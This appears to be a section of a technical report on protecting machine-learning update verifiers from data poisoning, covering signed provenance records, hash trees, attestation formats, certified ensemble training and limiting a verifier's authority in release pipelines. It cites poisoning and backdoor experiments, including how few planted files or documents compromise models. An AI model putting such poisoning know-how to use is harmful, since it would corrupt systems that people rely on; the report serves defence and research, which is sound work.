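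| Collection time | 12 May 2026, 09:40 | Separate files from before and after an intrusion |
| Label and labeller | "Legitimate", analyst 17 | Review other labels by the same analyst |
| Transformations | Unpacked, then converted to features 27ab… by program version 8 | Repeat the conversion and compare the result |
| Dataset version | 31 | Find the other samples in that version |
| Training run | 112, with the code's hash and settings | Repeat the training |
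| Model hash | e07d… | Recognise the model where it is in use |
| Signatures | Supplier, analyst, training system | Check who vouched for which entry |

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same result. If someone changes one byte of the firmware, its hash no longer matches the recorded one. But an intruder who can replace the file may also be able to replace the recorded hash, so whoever is responsible for an entry in the record signs it, much as a vendor signs an update.

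The supplier signs the file on delivery, the analyst signs the label days later, and the training system signs its entries after the run. One sample may also end up in dozens of dataset versions and models. It is therefore easier to keep separate records for the sample, the dataset and the training run, and to link them by including the hash of each earlier record in the next one.

### How a hash tree protects a dataset

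Signing each sample separately shows that each one is genuine, but it doesn't reveal whether any samples have been deleted, because the remaining signatures are still valid. A hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree, makes deletions detectable by combining the hashes of all the samples into a single hash, the root, which the maker then signs.

This example uses four samples, A to D, and a toy hash function with two-digit results. The function combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 7 and the right one by 3, adding the products and keeping the last two digits. The table shows what happens when someone changes the label of sample C.

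| Hash | Original dataset | After the change to C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | 12 |
| B | 45 | 45 |
| C | 78 | 06 |
| D | 31 | 31 |
| A and B | 84 + 135 = 219, so 19 | 19 |
| C and D | 546 + 93 = 639, so 39 | 42 + 93 = 135, so 35 |
| Root | 133 + 117 = 250, so 50 | 133 + 105 = 238, so 38 |

The maker signed the root, 50. A training program that recomputes the tree and gets 38 can stop before it trains on the altered data. If the maker kept the original tree, the maker can also find the change by working down from the root. The hash for A and B matches, the one for C and D doesn't, and below that only C's hash differs. With 120,000 samples, this search goes through 17 levels.

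The tree also makes it quick to check a single sample. The maker can show that D belongs to the signed dataset using only D, the hashes 78 and 19, and the signed root. For a dataset of a million samples, the maker would need 20 hashes instead of two.

(It would be easy to find other samples that give a root of 50 with this toy function, which is why real trees use functions like SHA-256.)

A hash tree can detect only changes made after someone signed the root. If C's label had already been wrong then, the signed root would have been 38 and every later check would have passed.

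### Two designs for signed training data

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes VAMP, an early design from Microsoft adapted from a system for authenticating news photos and videos. The publisher of a dataset creates and signs a manifest, a small file with hashes of the data and labels. The developer checks the manifest before training, then creates another for the finished model that points to the datasets' manifests. VAMP does the same for the training software, because an intruder could tamper with that instead. It can also store the manifests in a shared ledger that preserves their order of arrival, so nobody can later insert one with a false date.

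Stokes and colleagues contrast hash checks with statistical screening, which produces both false positives and false negatives. A hash check makes practically no errors, but it detects only changes. They assume that VAMP's own computers and software tools are secure, and they report no speed measurements or tests against an attack.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) proposes a hash tree for a classifier that recognises vehicles by their sound. The bottom hashes cover each sample's identifier, label, original recording and computed features. Including the features is also useful for an update verifier, since an insider could change a firmware file's entry in the feature store without changing the file itself. The maker signs the root and can publish it in an append-only log. The training program checks the data against the root and aborts if they don't match.

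Dahme's experiment tested the attack that the tree is meant to prevent. He relabelled 48 recordings of trucks as cars, 0.5% of the data. The model then classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only 2.7% of the recordings, so misclassifying every truck could lower overall accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. A verifier's errors on a rare controller would likewise have little effect on its overall accuracy.

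The exact figures are doubtful. If the clean model had recognised most trucks, accuracy should have fallen by more than two points, but it didn't change. Dahme also reports relabelling 192 truck recordings in another test, although the training set had only about 182.

### Attestations for datasets and models

Software developers already sign records of how they build programs, and some of the same formats can describe training. One is in-toto, a framework for signed statements, or attestations, about the steps of a supply chain. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), each statement has one or more subjects, a predicate type and a predicate. For a verifier, the subject could be the hash of the model file and the predicate type could be "training run". The predicate would hold the root of the dataset, the settings and the hash of the training code.

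Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification, uses this format for builds and defines levels for how well a build process resists tampering. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added requirements for how developers write, review and manage source code (SLSA, 2025). Google (2023) argued that training a model is a kind of build, so the same rules could apply, but that SLSA needed more work on describing datasets as dependencies. That gap hasn't closed, and a talk at an OpenSSF (2026) event in October listed fragmented histories, training environments that nobody can verify, unsigned models and editable pipeline logs as problems in a working pipeline.

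The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) also has a format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe it as a list of files and their hashes under one signature. The list can include datasets as well as the model's own files. But in *Signing the Future*, an OpenSSF podcast from July 2026, Maruseac still described signing datasets as a future extension. The signing software treats a model as a folder of files, so it could hash a dataset the same way, but the signed statement would wrongly describe the folder as a model.

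Version 1.1 came out in October 2025, and Maruseac expected 1.2 soon. A later version is meant to put all the statements about a model into one file, because a model that has gone through many steps can now need dozens of files. The developers first proposed a file with one signed statement per line, but Maruseac notes that someone could delete a line from such a file, the same gap that a hash tree closes for samples.

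A bill of materials lists what a product contains. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have versions that cover models and datasets. Such a list can show that a model used a certain dataset, but *Agentic process evidence* points out that it doesn't record the process that produced the result. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating any of these records as automatic proof that a system is safe.

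### Linking a model to its data

A signed record that names a dataset and a model shows only that the signer claims to have trained one on the other. An insider could train the model on altered data but record the root hash of the clean dataset. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) states that current approaches lack an efficient way to tie records of training data to the resulting models.

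*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses special hardware to run training in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a computer that can sign a report on the software it is running. Atlas hashes everything that enters or leaves each step and includes the hashes of earlier attestations in later ones, so an auditor can trace a model back to its data. In preliminary tests that fine-tuned two text models, Atlas increased training time by less than 8%.

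For a maker with a small, tree-based verifier, a simpler option may be to have a second team repeat the training from the signed dataset. If the training software gives reproducible results, the same code, settings and random seed should produce a file with the same hash. If the hashes differ, the maker can investigate before using the model.

### What the checks cost

Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, measured how long it takes to authenticate data during training. They used CIFAR-10, the image collection from the screening experiments, and HellaSwag, a text collection. The table shows the share of data-processing time that authentication took when the program loaded 32 samples at a time.

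| Data | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 41% | 13% |
| Text | 76% | 5% |

Training programs usually shuffle their data, so samples from different sources arrive mixed together. Sentry handles this by adding up each source's hashes separately instead of arranging them in a tree, since the order of the samples doesn't affect the total. At the end, each total must match the one that the source signed. Going from one source to 128 increased authentication time by only 15%. Storing a hash and a source for every sample took 5% to 6.5% more space.

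Hashing a verifier's training data should take little time. Gan and Ghodsi report that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash a language model of about 8.6 gigabytes. At that speed, hashing 120,000 program files with an average size of one megabyte would take about six minutes. Getting suppliers and analysts to sign their entries would probably take much more effort.

### What government agencies recommend

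The main official guidance is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May 2025 with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers AI systems in general, including those of critical infrastructure operators.

The agencies recommend that organisations buy or collect data from authoritative sources where possible and log the data's path through the system. Organisations should sign a dataset when it arrives, and anyone who changes it later should sign the new version. Organisations should add changed samples to the database as new entries with a description of the change. Before each training run, they should check the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the training and audit the whole database.

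They also advise using signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge. Dahme recommends the same because records of training data may have to remain trustworthy for a decade or more, as they would for a carmaker that supports a car for 15 years. Someone who could forge old signatures could also invent a history for a poisoned file.

Some public datasets contain only web addresses, from which users download the files. Someone who buys an expired domain can replace the files at its addresses, and the agencies estimate that an effective attack can cost as little as $60. They recommend that publishers include a hash for every file and that users discard any download that doesn't match its hash.

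Experiments on poisoning cast doubt on two of the recommendations. The NSA and its partners suggest that slow changes in a model's performance probably come from ordinary drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. But an attacker can poison a detector slowly so that the change looks like drift, as Rubinstein and colleagues showed with network traffic. The agencies also recommend adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison. In language-model experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model even when the clean data grew more than twentyfold.

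### Which attacks the records expose

The table shows how signed records would affect the routes of attack described in earlier sections. The entries are inferred from how the records work, assuming that the maker checks the records before each training run and that the signing keys are safe.

| Route of attack | Does a check expose it? | How the records can still help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing a file, label or feature after signing | Yes | They identify the altered sample |
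| Replacing a public file before download | Yes, if the publisher signed its hash | |
| Replacing the finished model | Yes | |
| Getting a harmless file mislabelled through antivirus verdicts | No | They show which labels came from those verdicts |
| Submitting harmless files with a trigger | No | They link files from the same account |
| Tampering with a supplier's build before it signs | No | They list the supplier's other files |
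| Sending false reports from a hacked car | No | They show which car sent what |
| Signing a false label as an authorised analyst | No | They identify the analyst's other labels |

In the last five cases, the maker would have an accurate record of a poisoned sample. The record for the DAEMON Tools installers of April 2026 would have the correct source, signature and hash, and only the label "legitimate" would be wrong.

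Software attestations have the same limit. SLSA does not address organisations that intentionally produce malicious software, and gives a fake anti-spyware program as an example. An accurate build record for that program would show that its makers built it as they intended.

Stokes and colleagues conclude that their method protects against one class of poisoning attack, a narrower claim than the one in their title, which is that it prevents poisoning. Clean-label backdoors fall outside that class if the adversary submits the files before anyone signs them. A maker that signs its training data therefore still needs to screen the data.

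### Finding every model trained on a bad source

Provenance records are probably most useful after someone has discovered an attack. Suppose a supplier reports that an intruder was in its build system from March to September. The classifier's maker can look up every sample the supplier delivered in that period, then every dataset version that contains one of them, then every model trained on those versions. It can stop using those models the same day, even if it can't yet tell which samples are poisoned.

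The search should also cover any labels that a poisoned verifier assigned. The record can identify them only if the "labeller" field contains the hash of the model that assigned the label, not just an entry such as "automatic".

OpenSSF is working towards this kind of search with GUAC, a tool that stores the links between software components as a graph. In Maruseac's example, someone marks an out-of-date dataset as unusable, and GUAC lists the models that need retraining. He presented this as a goal that might take a few years, because it requires signed records for every dataset and model in the chain.

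Searching by source can also find poison that statistical screening misses. If all 98 planted files in the simple backdoor example came from one supplier, removing everything from that supplier would eliminate them, however ordinary they looked. The maker would also lose the supplier's clean files, which carries the same risk of false rejections as filtering does.

A record can also show that a snapshot is genuine. If the maker published the root of its February dataset in an outside log that month, an intruder who arrived in March could not change the dataset without its root ceasing to match the logged one. Without such a log, an intruder with enough access could alter the snapshot and sign it again.

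### Choosing sources and limiting their share

The records can include any data that arrives, so the maker has to decide who may supply training data. The NSA and its partners suggest requiring data providers to provide a formal certificate that their data contain no known compromised material. The certificate makes the provider accountable, but a provider unaware of an intrusion can sign it in good faith.

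A waiting period may help more with public files. The agencies describe how someone can edit Wikipedia just before one of its regular public copies is made, so that the copy includes the edits before anyone corrects them. They propose delaying publication until reviewers have checked the recent edits. A maker could similarly hold files from a public platform for several weeks and then fetch the antivirus verdicts again, since some wrong verdicts will have changed by then.

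A quota limits how many samples any one source can contribute. The best Windows backdoor by Severi and colleagues needed 1,500 to 6,000 planted files in a training set of 600,000. If no source could supply more than 100 files, the adversary would need 15 to 60 sources. Getting that many is hard if each source is a company with a contract, but easy if anyone can open a new account in a minute. The maker should therefore apply the quota to identities that are hard to create.

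Quotas have other weaknesses:

- Some attacks need very few files. Five mislabelled copies of one program were often enough for Yang, Wang and colleagues, so the maker also has to remove near-copies.
- A shared component can carry the same trigger into files from many sources, as Shapira and colleagues suggested for a popular open-source library. A bill of materials for each file would let the maker count how many files contain that component.
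- A firmware maker may have only three suppliers, and a strict quota would discard most of its useful data.

The official guidance contains no quotas. Its closest recommendation, for data collected from the open web, is that a developer could accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. For software, the equivalent might be to label a file "legitimate" only if several independent parties distribute the same file. This rule would not have helped with DAEMON Tools, because every copy of the altered installer came from the same build.

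A maker that knows the source of every sample can also train separate models on different sources, so that one bad source affects only some of them.

### Labellers and insiders

A person who can collect a file, label it and add it to the training set can poison the verifier without help. Separation of duties divides these steps, so that one person might collect the files, another label them and a third approve each new dataset version. An insider then needs an accomplice or someone else's signing key. Software teams use a similar rule for code. SLSA cites the case of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, where a contractor added code that redirected funds to himself, and notes that a second person reviewing the change could have caught it.

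A second analyst's opinion on a label adds little if both analysts rely on the same evidence, such as one antivirus report, because an error in it is likely to mislead them both. If a rule assigned the label, such as one that treats everything the maker signed as legitimate, the record should name the rule so that the maker can find and recheck the labels it assigned.

A maker with 20 releases a year can have two people label each one, but it can only check a sample of 120,000 public files. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a random check of 300 files has a 95% chance of including at least one mislabelled file. If only 0.06% are wrong, as with 100 mislabelled copies in the experiment by Yang, Wang and colleagues, the chance falls to 16%.

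Insiders have already sabotaged training. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance who interfered with the company's internal models. OpenSSF describes sabotage in which one intern altered a saved copy of another's partly trained model. Training resumed from that copy and produced a model with poor accuracy. A hash check before resuming would have exposed the change, which is one reason Gan and Ghodsi recommend checking data and models before every use.

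A false label passes all such checks if an analyst deliberately signs it. The signature identifies the key used to approve the label, which may deter the analyst and helps the maker find other labels to review. It doesn't prove who used the key, because an intruder may have stolen it.

The people who run the checks also need supervision. VAMP assumes that its own infrastructure is secure, and Spoczynski and colleagues likewise trust the services that store and verify Atlas's records. Someone who can change the checking program can make it accept any root. The maker can reduce this risk by running the check on a separate system whose administrators have no access to the training data.

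## Training methods that tolerate poisoned samples

Screening misses some poison, and signed records don't reveal that a file was already poisoned when its source signed it. A maker should therefore expect a few poisoned files to reach the training set, and can choose a training method that limits their influence on the verifier. Some methods provide a robustness certificate, a proof that a given verdict can't change if at most a stated number of training samples are corrupted. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on images and in a few cases on malware, but apparently never on an update verifier.

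### One model for each part of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a certified method with four steps:

1. A hash function turns each training file into a number.
2. The remainder after dividing that number by *k* assigns the file to one of *k* parts.
3. The maker trains a separate model on each part.
4. Every model judges a new update, and the majority verdict wins.

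The hash must depend only on the file itself, so that adding a file changes only one part. If the maker instead assigned the files to parts in turn, one extra file at the front would move every later file to a different part, and all the models could change.

The certificate follows from this. Suppose 80 of 101 models reject an update and 21 accept it, a margin of 59 votes. One planted file affects one model. At worst, that model switches from rejecting to accepting, so the vote becomes 79 to 22 and the margin falls by 2. After 29 planted files the vote is at worst 51 to 50, and the pipeline still rejects the update. A 30th file could reverse the verdict. In general, for an odd number of models,

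certified number of planted files = (majority votes − minority votes) / 2, rounded down

An even number of models can tie, and the tie-breaking rule can lower the result by one. A file the adversary alters counts as two changes because it leaves one part and may enter another.

The proof assumes that one planted file gives the adversary full control of a model and that every planted file lands in a different part. It therefore holds even if the adversary knows the hash function, and regardless of whether the planted files are labeled correctly.

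This method requires that the models share nothing an adversary could influence. The same set of files must always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the files before training and fix the random seeds. They also had to correct the training procedure they had borrowed, which scaled each image using statistics from the whole training set. One planted image would have changed those statistics and affected every model. A verifier would have the same weakness if its maker used all the training data to select the most important features.

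### What a certificate says about a verdict

A certificate applies to one verdict, which may be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test samples that the ensemble (the group of models) classifies correctly and with a certificate of at least a given size.

The maker sees only the votes of models that may already be poisoned. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022) point out in *BagFlip* that such a guarantee also applies to these votes. If the margin is large enough, an ensemble trained without the poison would have reached the same verdict.

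Partitioning therefore also limits backdoors, if the maker counts the votes on the update as it arrived, including the trigger. Suppose 61 of 101 models accept a malicious update that carries a trigger. The margin is 21, so the certificate covers 10 planted files. If the adversary planted 10 or fewer, models trained without them would also have accepted the update, so the attack is evasion. If the adversary planted more, the certificate gives no assurance. A maker that wants protection against 29 planted files could automatically accept only updates that get at least 80 votes, and have someone review the rest. This rule is an inference from the proof. The amount of extra review would depend on how many legitimate updates get fewer than 80 votes.

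The certificate's limit applies to the total number of planted files still in the training set, however long ago they were added. An adversary who plants one file a month would exceed a limit of 29 after two and a half years.

### Why a poison rate of 1% is out of reach

Many of the backdoor experiments used a poison rate of 1%, which is 1,200 files in a training set of 120,000. A verdict is certified against 1,200 insertions only if its margin exceeds 2,400 votes. If all the models agree, the maker needs at least 2,401 of them, each trained on about 50 files. If only 80% agree, the margin is 60% of the votes, and the maker needs at least 4,001 models, each trained on about 30 files. But models trained on so few files make more mistakes, which reduces agreement further.

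Levine and Feizi measured this effect on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), small photos (CIFAR-10) and images of German traffic signs. The last column gives how many images can be inserted or deleted before certified accuracy falls below 50%.

| Images | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
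| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photos | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photos | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photos | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are so easy to recognise that a vote among poor models is still usually right. For the photos and traffic signs, adding parts lowered both the accuracy and the certificate. Even the best result for photos is far below the over 90% accuracy that ordinary models reach on CIFAR-10.

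Rare products would be affected most. If the training data is split into 101 parts, at least 71 models will be trained without any firmware from a controller that has only 30 releases. Those models form a majority, and they may well reject the controller's next update.

Attacks that need only a few files, such as five mislabelled copies of one program, are much easier to rule out. With 101 parts, a vote of 56 to 45 certifies a verdict against five insertions, and each model still has nearly 1,200 of the 120,000 files to learn from. A maker may therefore benefit more from a moderate number of parts, which protects against small targeted attacks, than from thousands of parts meant to withstand a 1% poison rate.

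### Random bags

Bagging trains each model on a "bag" of files drawn at random from the whole training set, with repeats allowed. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove that this also limits the effect of inserted, deleted or altered samples. For insertions the argument is short. If the training set has *n* clean files and *r* planted ones, a bag of *m* files contains no planted file with probability

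*q* = (*n* / (*n* + *r*))^*m*

Models trained on clean bags vote as they would have without the attack. Let *g* be the gap between the two verdicts' shares of those votes. In the worst case, every other model votes for the wrong verdict. The right one still wins if

*q* · *g* > 1 − *q*

With 120,000 clean files, bags of 50 and a vote of 80% to 20% (*g* = 0.6), the verdict withstands up to 1,133 planted files. Partitioning the same data into 2,400 parts of 50 files, with the same split of votes, guarantees the verdict against only about 720. The partitioning guarantee is lower because it must hold even if the adversary corrupts only models that would have voted correctly. With random bags, the adversary can't choose which models to corrupt, so some planted files fall into bags whose models would have been wrong anyway.

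The bags must be small for bagging to certify a verdict. An ordinary random forest also uses bagging, but each tree usually draws as many files as the training set contains, so a single planted file ends up in the samples of about 63% of the trees. By the formula above, such a forest can't certify a verdict against even one planted file, even if all its trees agree.

Bagging certificates also carry some uncertainty, because the maker has to estimate the vote shares from a limited number of models. Jia and colleagues used 1,000 models with bags of 100 images and achieved a certified accuracy of 91.1% on handwritten digits with 100 poisoned images. Zhang and colleagues note that such methods need new models after a fixed number of predictions, while a partitioned ensemble can reuse its models. The need for new models matters less to a maker with 20 updates a year than to a package registry.

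These certificates treat each verdict separately, as if the adversary could plant a different set of files for each one. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead calculates how many verdicts one set of poisoned files could change at the same time. An exact answer takes too long to compute for a large test set, so the paper divides the test samples into small groups and adds up the worst case for each. This gives a more realistic limit on how much a saboteur could reduce overall accuracy. For an adversary with a single malicious update, the relevant certificate is the one for that update's verdict.

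Chen and colleagues also replace the random draw with hash functions, which limit how many bags any one file can be in. In ordinary bagging, a file can end up in many bags by chance.

### Results on Windows malware

Zhang and colleagues' BagFlip method combines bagging with random noise. It changes each feature with a small probability, both in the training files and in the file being classified. The noise is meant to reduce the effect of small alterations, including a trigger in the file being classified.

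Zhang and colleagues tested bagging and BagFlip on EMBER, which has 600,000 training files. They trained 1,000 neural networks, each on a bag of about 300 files. The table shows certified accuracy when the adversary can change any features of the stated number of training files.

| Method | None | 300 (0.05%) | 600 (0.10%) | 900 (0.15%) | 1,200 (0.20%) | 1,500 (0.25%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
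| Bagging, bags of 300 | 82.7% | 76.3% | 72.9% | 61.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Bagging, bags of 280 | 79.1% | 76.2% | 73.5% | 68.5% | 14.7% | 0% |
| BagFlip, 5% noise | 79.2% | 76.8% | 72.4% | 62.0% | 30.4% | 0% |
| BagFlip, 10% noise | 78.2% | 70.8% | 63.2% | 41.2% | 11.6% | 0% |

The certificates stop giving guarantees at the point where attacks begin to work well, since the best trigger by Severi and colleagues needed no more than 1,500 planted files to do so. A certified accuracy of 0% means only that the proof can no longer rule out a successful attack at this rate, not that an attack would succeed.

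The loss of accuracy is probably a bigger obstacle. Without any poison, the best of these ensembles misclassifies about one file in six, while the ordinary neural network that Nguyen and colleagues trained on EMBER files misclassified about one in a hundred. The set-ups differ, and Zhang and colleagues reduced every feature to two values, so the small bags may not explain the whole gap. Still, few makers would accept such an error rate to get a guarantee that covers 0.2% of the training set.

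BagFlip's certificate against triggers is stronger than the one partitioning gives, but much harder to obtain. It guarantees that the poisoned ensemble classifies a file with a trigger the same way the clean ensemble classifies the file without it, so it also rules out evasion. In a test on distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, where the adversary could change one feature or label per image, BagFlip was 97% accurate. Its certified accuracy was 81% with no poison, 60% when the adversary could alter 0.5% of the training set, and zero at 1%. On EMBER, the certificates against triggers were nearly useless even for triggers that change a single feature, and the malware triggers described earlier changed 8 or more.

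BagFlip also assumes that the adversary alters files already in the training set. Its proof doesn't directly cover new files, such as those an outsider would submit to a public platform.

### Certificates against false labels

If the adversary can change labels but not files, the maker can get stronger guarantees and lose less accuracy. Levine and Feizi train every model on all the images without their labels, and divide only the labels among the models. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, half of the test images were certified to be classified correctly despite 392 false labels. Accuracy was 89.0%, compared with 44.5% for ordinary partitioning into 1,000 parts.

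Their most striking result is for a two-class problem, like update verification. They sorted images of the digits 1 and 7 into two clusters without labels, so the labels were needed only to determine which cluster was which digit. The classifier was 95.5% accurate and would have given the same verdicts with 5,952 of its 13,007 labels flipped. Legitimate and malicious programs are unlikely to form two such distinct clusters, because each class contains many unrelated kinds of software.

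Partition certificates are also pessimistic, since they assume that one false label can change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a calculation for each model. Suppose five models all reject an update, and changing their votes would take 4, 6, 7, 9 and 12 false labels. The ordinary certificate is 2, because it assumes that three false labels could change three votes. The adversary actually needs at least 4 + 6 + 7 = 17, so the verdict can withstand 16 false labels.

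Of these combinations, EnsembleCert finds the one that needs the fewest false labels, for any number of classes. An extremely wide neural network behaves like a simpler kind of model, which lets EnsembleCert calculate exactly how many false labels it takes to change each model's vote. On CIFAR-10, the median number of false labels it certified against with ten parts was up to 26.5% higher than the ordinary certificate's with 1,000 parts. Needing so few parts would help a firmware maker with little data.

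Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried neural networks and linear classifiers, but not the decision trees that many malware classifiers use. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier certificates for single decision trees, and it might be possible to add these up in the same way.

| Method | Inserted files | Changed labels | Triggers in the new file | Accuracy without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
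| Partitioning | Yes | Yes | Not separately | 70% with 50 parts, 45% with 1,000 (CIFAR-10) |
| Partitioning of labels only | No | Yes | Not separately | 91% with 50 parts, 89% with 1,000 (CIFAR-10) |
| Bagging | Yes | Yes | Not separately | 79% to 83% (EMBER) |
| BagFlip | No | Yes | Yes, but hardly at all on EMBER | 78% to 79% (EMBER) |
| EnsembleCert | No | Yes | Not separately | Depends on the parts, which can be few and large |

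"Not separately" means that the certificate applies to the update as it arrives, with or without a trigger.

The label-only methods suit a maker that worries about a careless or dishonest analyst. They don't cover label spoofing through VirusTotal, because that attack adds new files along with the false labels.

### Ensembles without a proof

Some ensembles are much smaller and offer no certificate. Anisetti and colleagues, whose tests of random label flips on Android apps appear in an earlier section, proposed an ensemble of up to 21 random forests, each trained on a separate part of the data. They report that even the smallest ensemble protected against label flipping, with a modest increase in computing time and memory.

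The protection probably comes from voting among the forests, which cancels out errors they don't share. It can't come from keeping most of the models clean, because an adversary who flips 10% of the labels at random leaves about 10% false labels in each part of the training data. Anisetti and colleagues tested only random poisoning. An adversary who aims every planted file at the same target would cause shared errors, which voting would not cancel out.

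Their design also loses the guarantee that 21 separate models could provide, which would cover at most 10 planted files. After hashing, it assigns the files in each hash group to the forests in turn, so that all the forests get equally large and varied training sets. Adding one file can therefore move many others to different forests.

Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, question whether spreading poison evenly helps. They give each training sample a risk score based on several signs of poisoning, then use the scores to assign samples to models. The method removes no samples, so a harmless sample with a high score still contributes to training. It is meant for attacks that flip labels so that a model detects a smaller share of one class, such as malware. Bena and colleagues report better robustness than with random or hash-based assignment,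 but only if the training set is "sufficiently robust" to begin with.

Spreading poisoned files evenly may be a poor defense. Suppose an adversary plants 42 files and the maker has 21 models, each trained on a separate part of the data. If the files spread evenly, every model gets two of them. If they all end up in three parts, 18 models stay clean and can outvote the other three. But it is hard to gather the poisoned files into a few parts without knowing which files are poisoned.

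### One vote for each source

A maker that knows where each file came from can hash the identity of the supplier or account instead of the file, so that everything from one source goes into the same part of the training data. A corrupted source then affects only one model, however many files it plants. If 80 of 101 models reject an update, 29 corrupted sources cannot reverse the verdict. This guarantee is inferred from Levine and Feizi's proof, which still holds if "file" is replaced by "source" throughout. Their experiments assigned individual images, not whole sources.

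Hashing by account instead of by file makes a large difference when one account plants many files. If the maker hashes each file separately, 6,000 planted files put about 59 into each of 101 parts, and every model may learn the backdoor. If the maker hashes by account, all 6,000 go into the same part and can change only one vote.

Like a quota, this works only if identities are hard to create. The source records also have to be signed, because someone who can change a file's recorded source can move the file into another part.

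It can also form the parts in other ways, each of which limits a different adversary:

| Parts formed by | The certificate counts | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File | Planted files | One source can plant thousands |
| Source | Corrupted sources | One analyst may label files from many sources |
| Labeller | Corrupted labellers | One supplier's files may go to many analysts |

A maker could train two ensembles, one with its training data partitioned by source and the other by labeller, and accept only updates that pass both. An adversary would then have to win both votes to get a malicious update accepted. False rejections would increase, since either ensemble could block a legitimate update.

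Partitioning by source creates problems that random partitioning avoids. Sources differ in size, so some models would be trained on thousands of files and others on a handful. Levine and Feizi found that even mild differences in size usually made the individual models slightly less accurate. Each model would also be trained on only a few suppliers' software, and might reject another supplier's firmware just because it is unlike its training data. Unpoisoned models would then disagree more often, which would shrink the margin and therefore the certificate. If a shared library contained a trigger, every source that used it would count as corrupted.

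A supplier of brake firmware delivers only legitimate files, so a model trained on those files alone would have no malware to learn from. If the maker gives every model the same public malware collection, one poisoned file in it could affect every model's vote. The maker would have to check the collection very carefully or divide it among the models as well.

A firmware maker with three suppliers can partition its training data by supplier and train three models, each with one vote. A unanimous verdict can withstand one corrupted supplier, but a two-to-one verdict can't withstand any. The maker could have an engineer examine any update that splits the vote.

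## Limiting the harm a poisoned verifier can do

No screening method, signed record or training method guarantees an unpoisoned verifier, so a maker also has to decide how much the rest of the update pipeline relies on the verifier's verdict. Nobody appears to have tested these design choices against a poisoned verifier. The design advice here is therefore inference, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

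### What the verdict is allowed to decide

Suppose an engineer's review catches 70% of malicious updates, the verifier catches 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Under the safest rule, the engineer reviews every update and the verifier can only add a rejection. A malicious update then gets through only if both miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the time. If an adversary has poisoned the verifier to accept the update, only the engineer can catch it, so its chance of getting through rises to 30%, the same as with no verifier.

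Other rules give the adversary more:

| Decision rule | Malicious updates that get through | The same, with the verifier poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer reviews everything, no verifier | 30% | 30% |
| Engineer reviews everything, verifier can add a rejection | 6% | 30% |
| Engineer reviews everything, a second engineer reviews what the verifier flags | 13% | 30% |
| Engineer reviews only what the verifier flags | 44% | 100% |
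| Verifier replaces the engineer | 20% | 100% |

If a human reviews only the updates that the verifier flags as suspicious, the verifier has replaced human review for the rest. In this example, that rule lets through more malware than the engineer working alone, even without poisoning. A package registry with thousands of releases a day may have to accept this, but a manufacturer with 20 updates a year can have a human review all of them.

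A verifier can also replace a check less visibly, such as when a low score shortens testing or speeds up the release. The code signature is the worst check to replace, because while it is required, a backdoor in the verifier is useless to an adversary who can't get an update signed.

The update process that Tacchella and colleagues propose follows the safest rule, which is to reject an update if it fails any check. The device immediately rejects an update whose component list includes a vulnerable component. Otherwise, it checks the formal proofs, or has a trusted server check them if its own processor is too weak, and rejects the update if any proof fails. A learned verifier could be one more check.

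The 30% limit holds only if the engineer works as carefully as before. If seeing "passed by the verifier" makes the engineer less thorough and the review catches only 40% of malicious updates, a poisoned verifier lets 60% through, twice as many as with no verifier. The maker can avoid this by hiding the verdict until the engineer has recorded a decision.

### Releasing an update in stages

A staged release limits how many devices a wrong verdict can affect. Suppose a maker with one million devices sends each update to 1% of them first, extends it to 10% after a week and releases it to the rest after two weeks. If the verifier accepts a malicious update and the fault shows in the first week, the maker can stop the release before it goes beyond the first 10,000 devices.

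| When the fault shows | Devices exposed |
| --- | --- |
| Days 1 to 7 | 10,000 |
| Days 8 to 14 | 100,000 |
| After day 14 | 1,000,000 |

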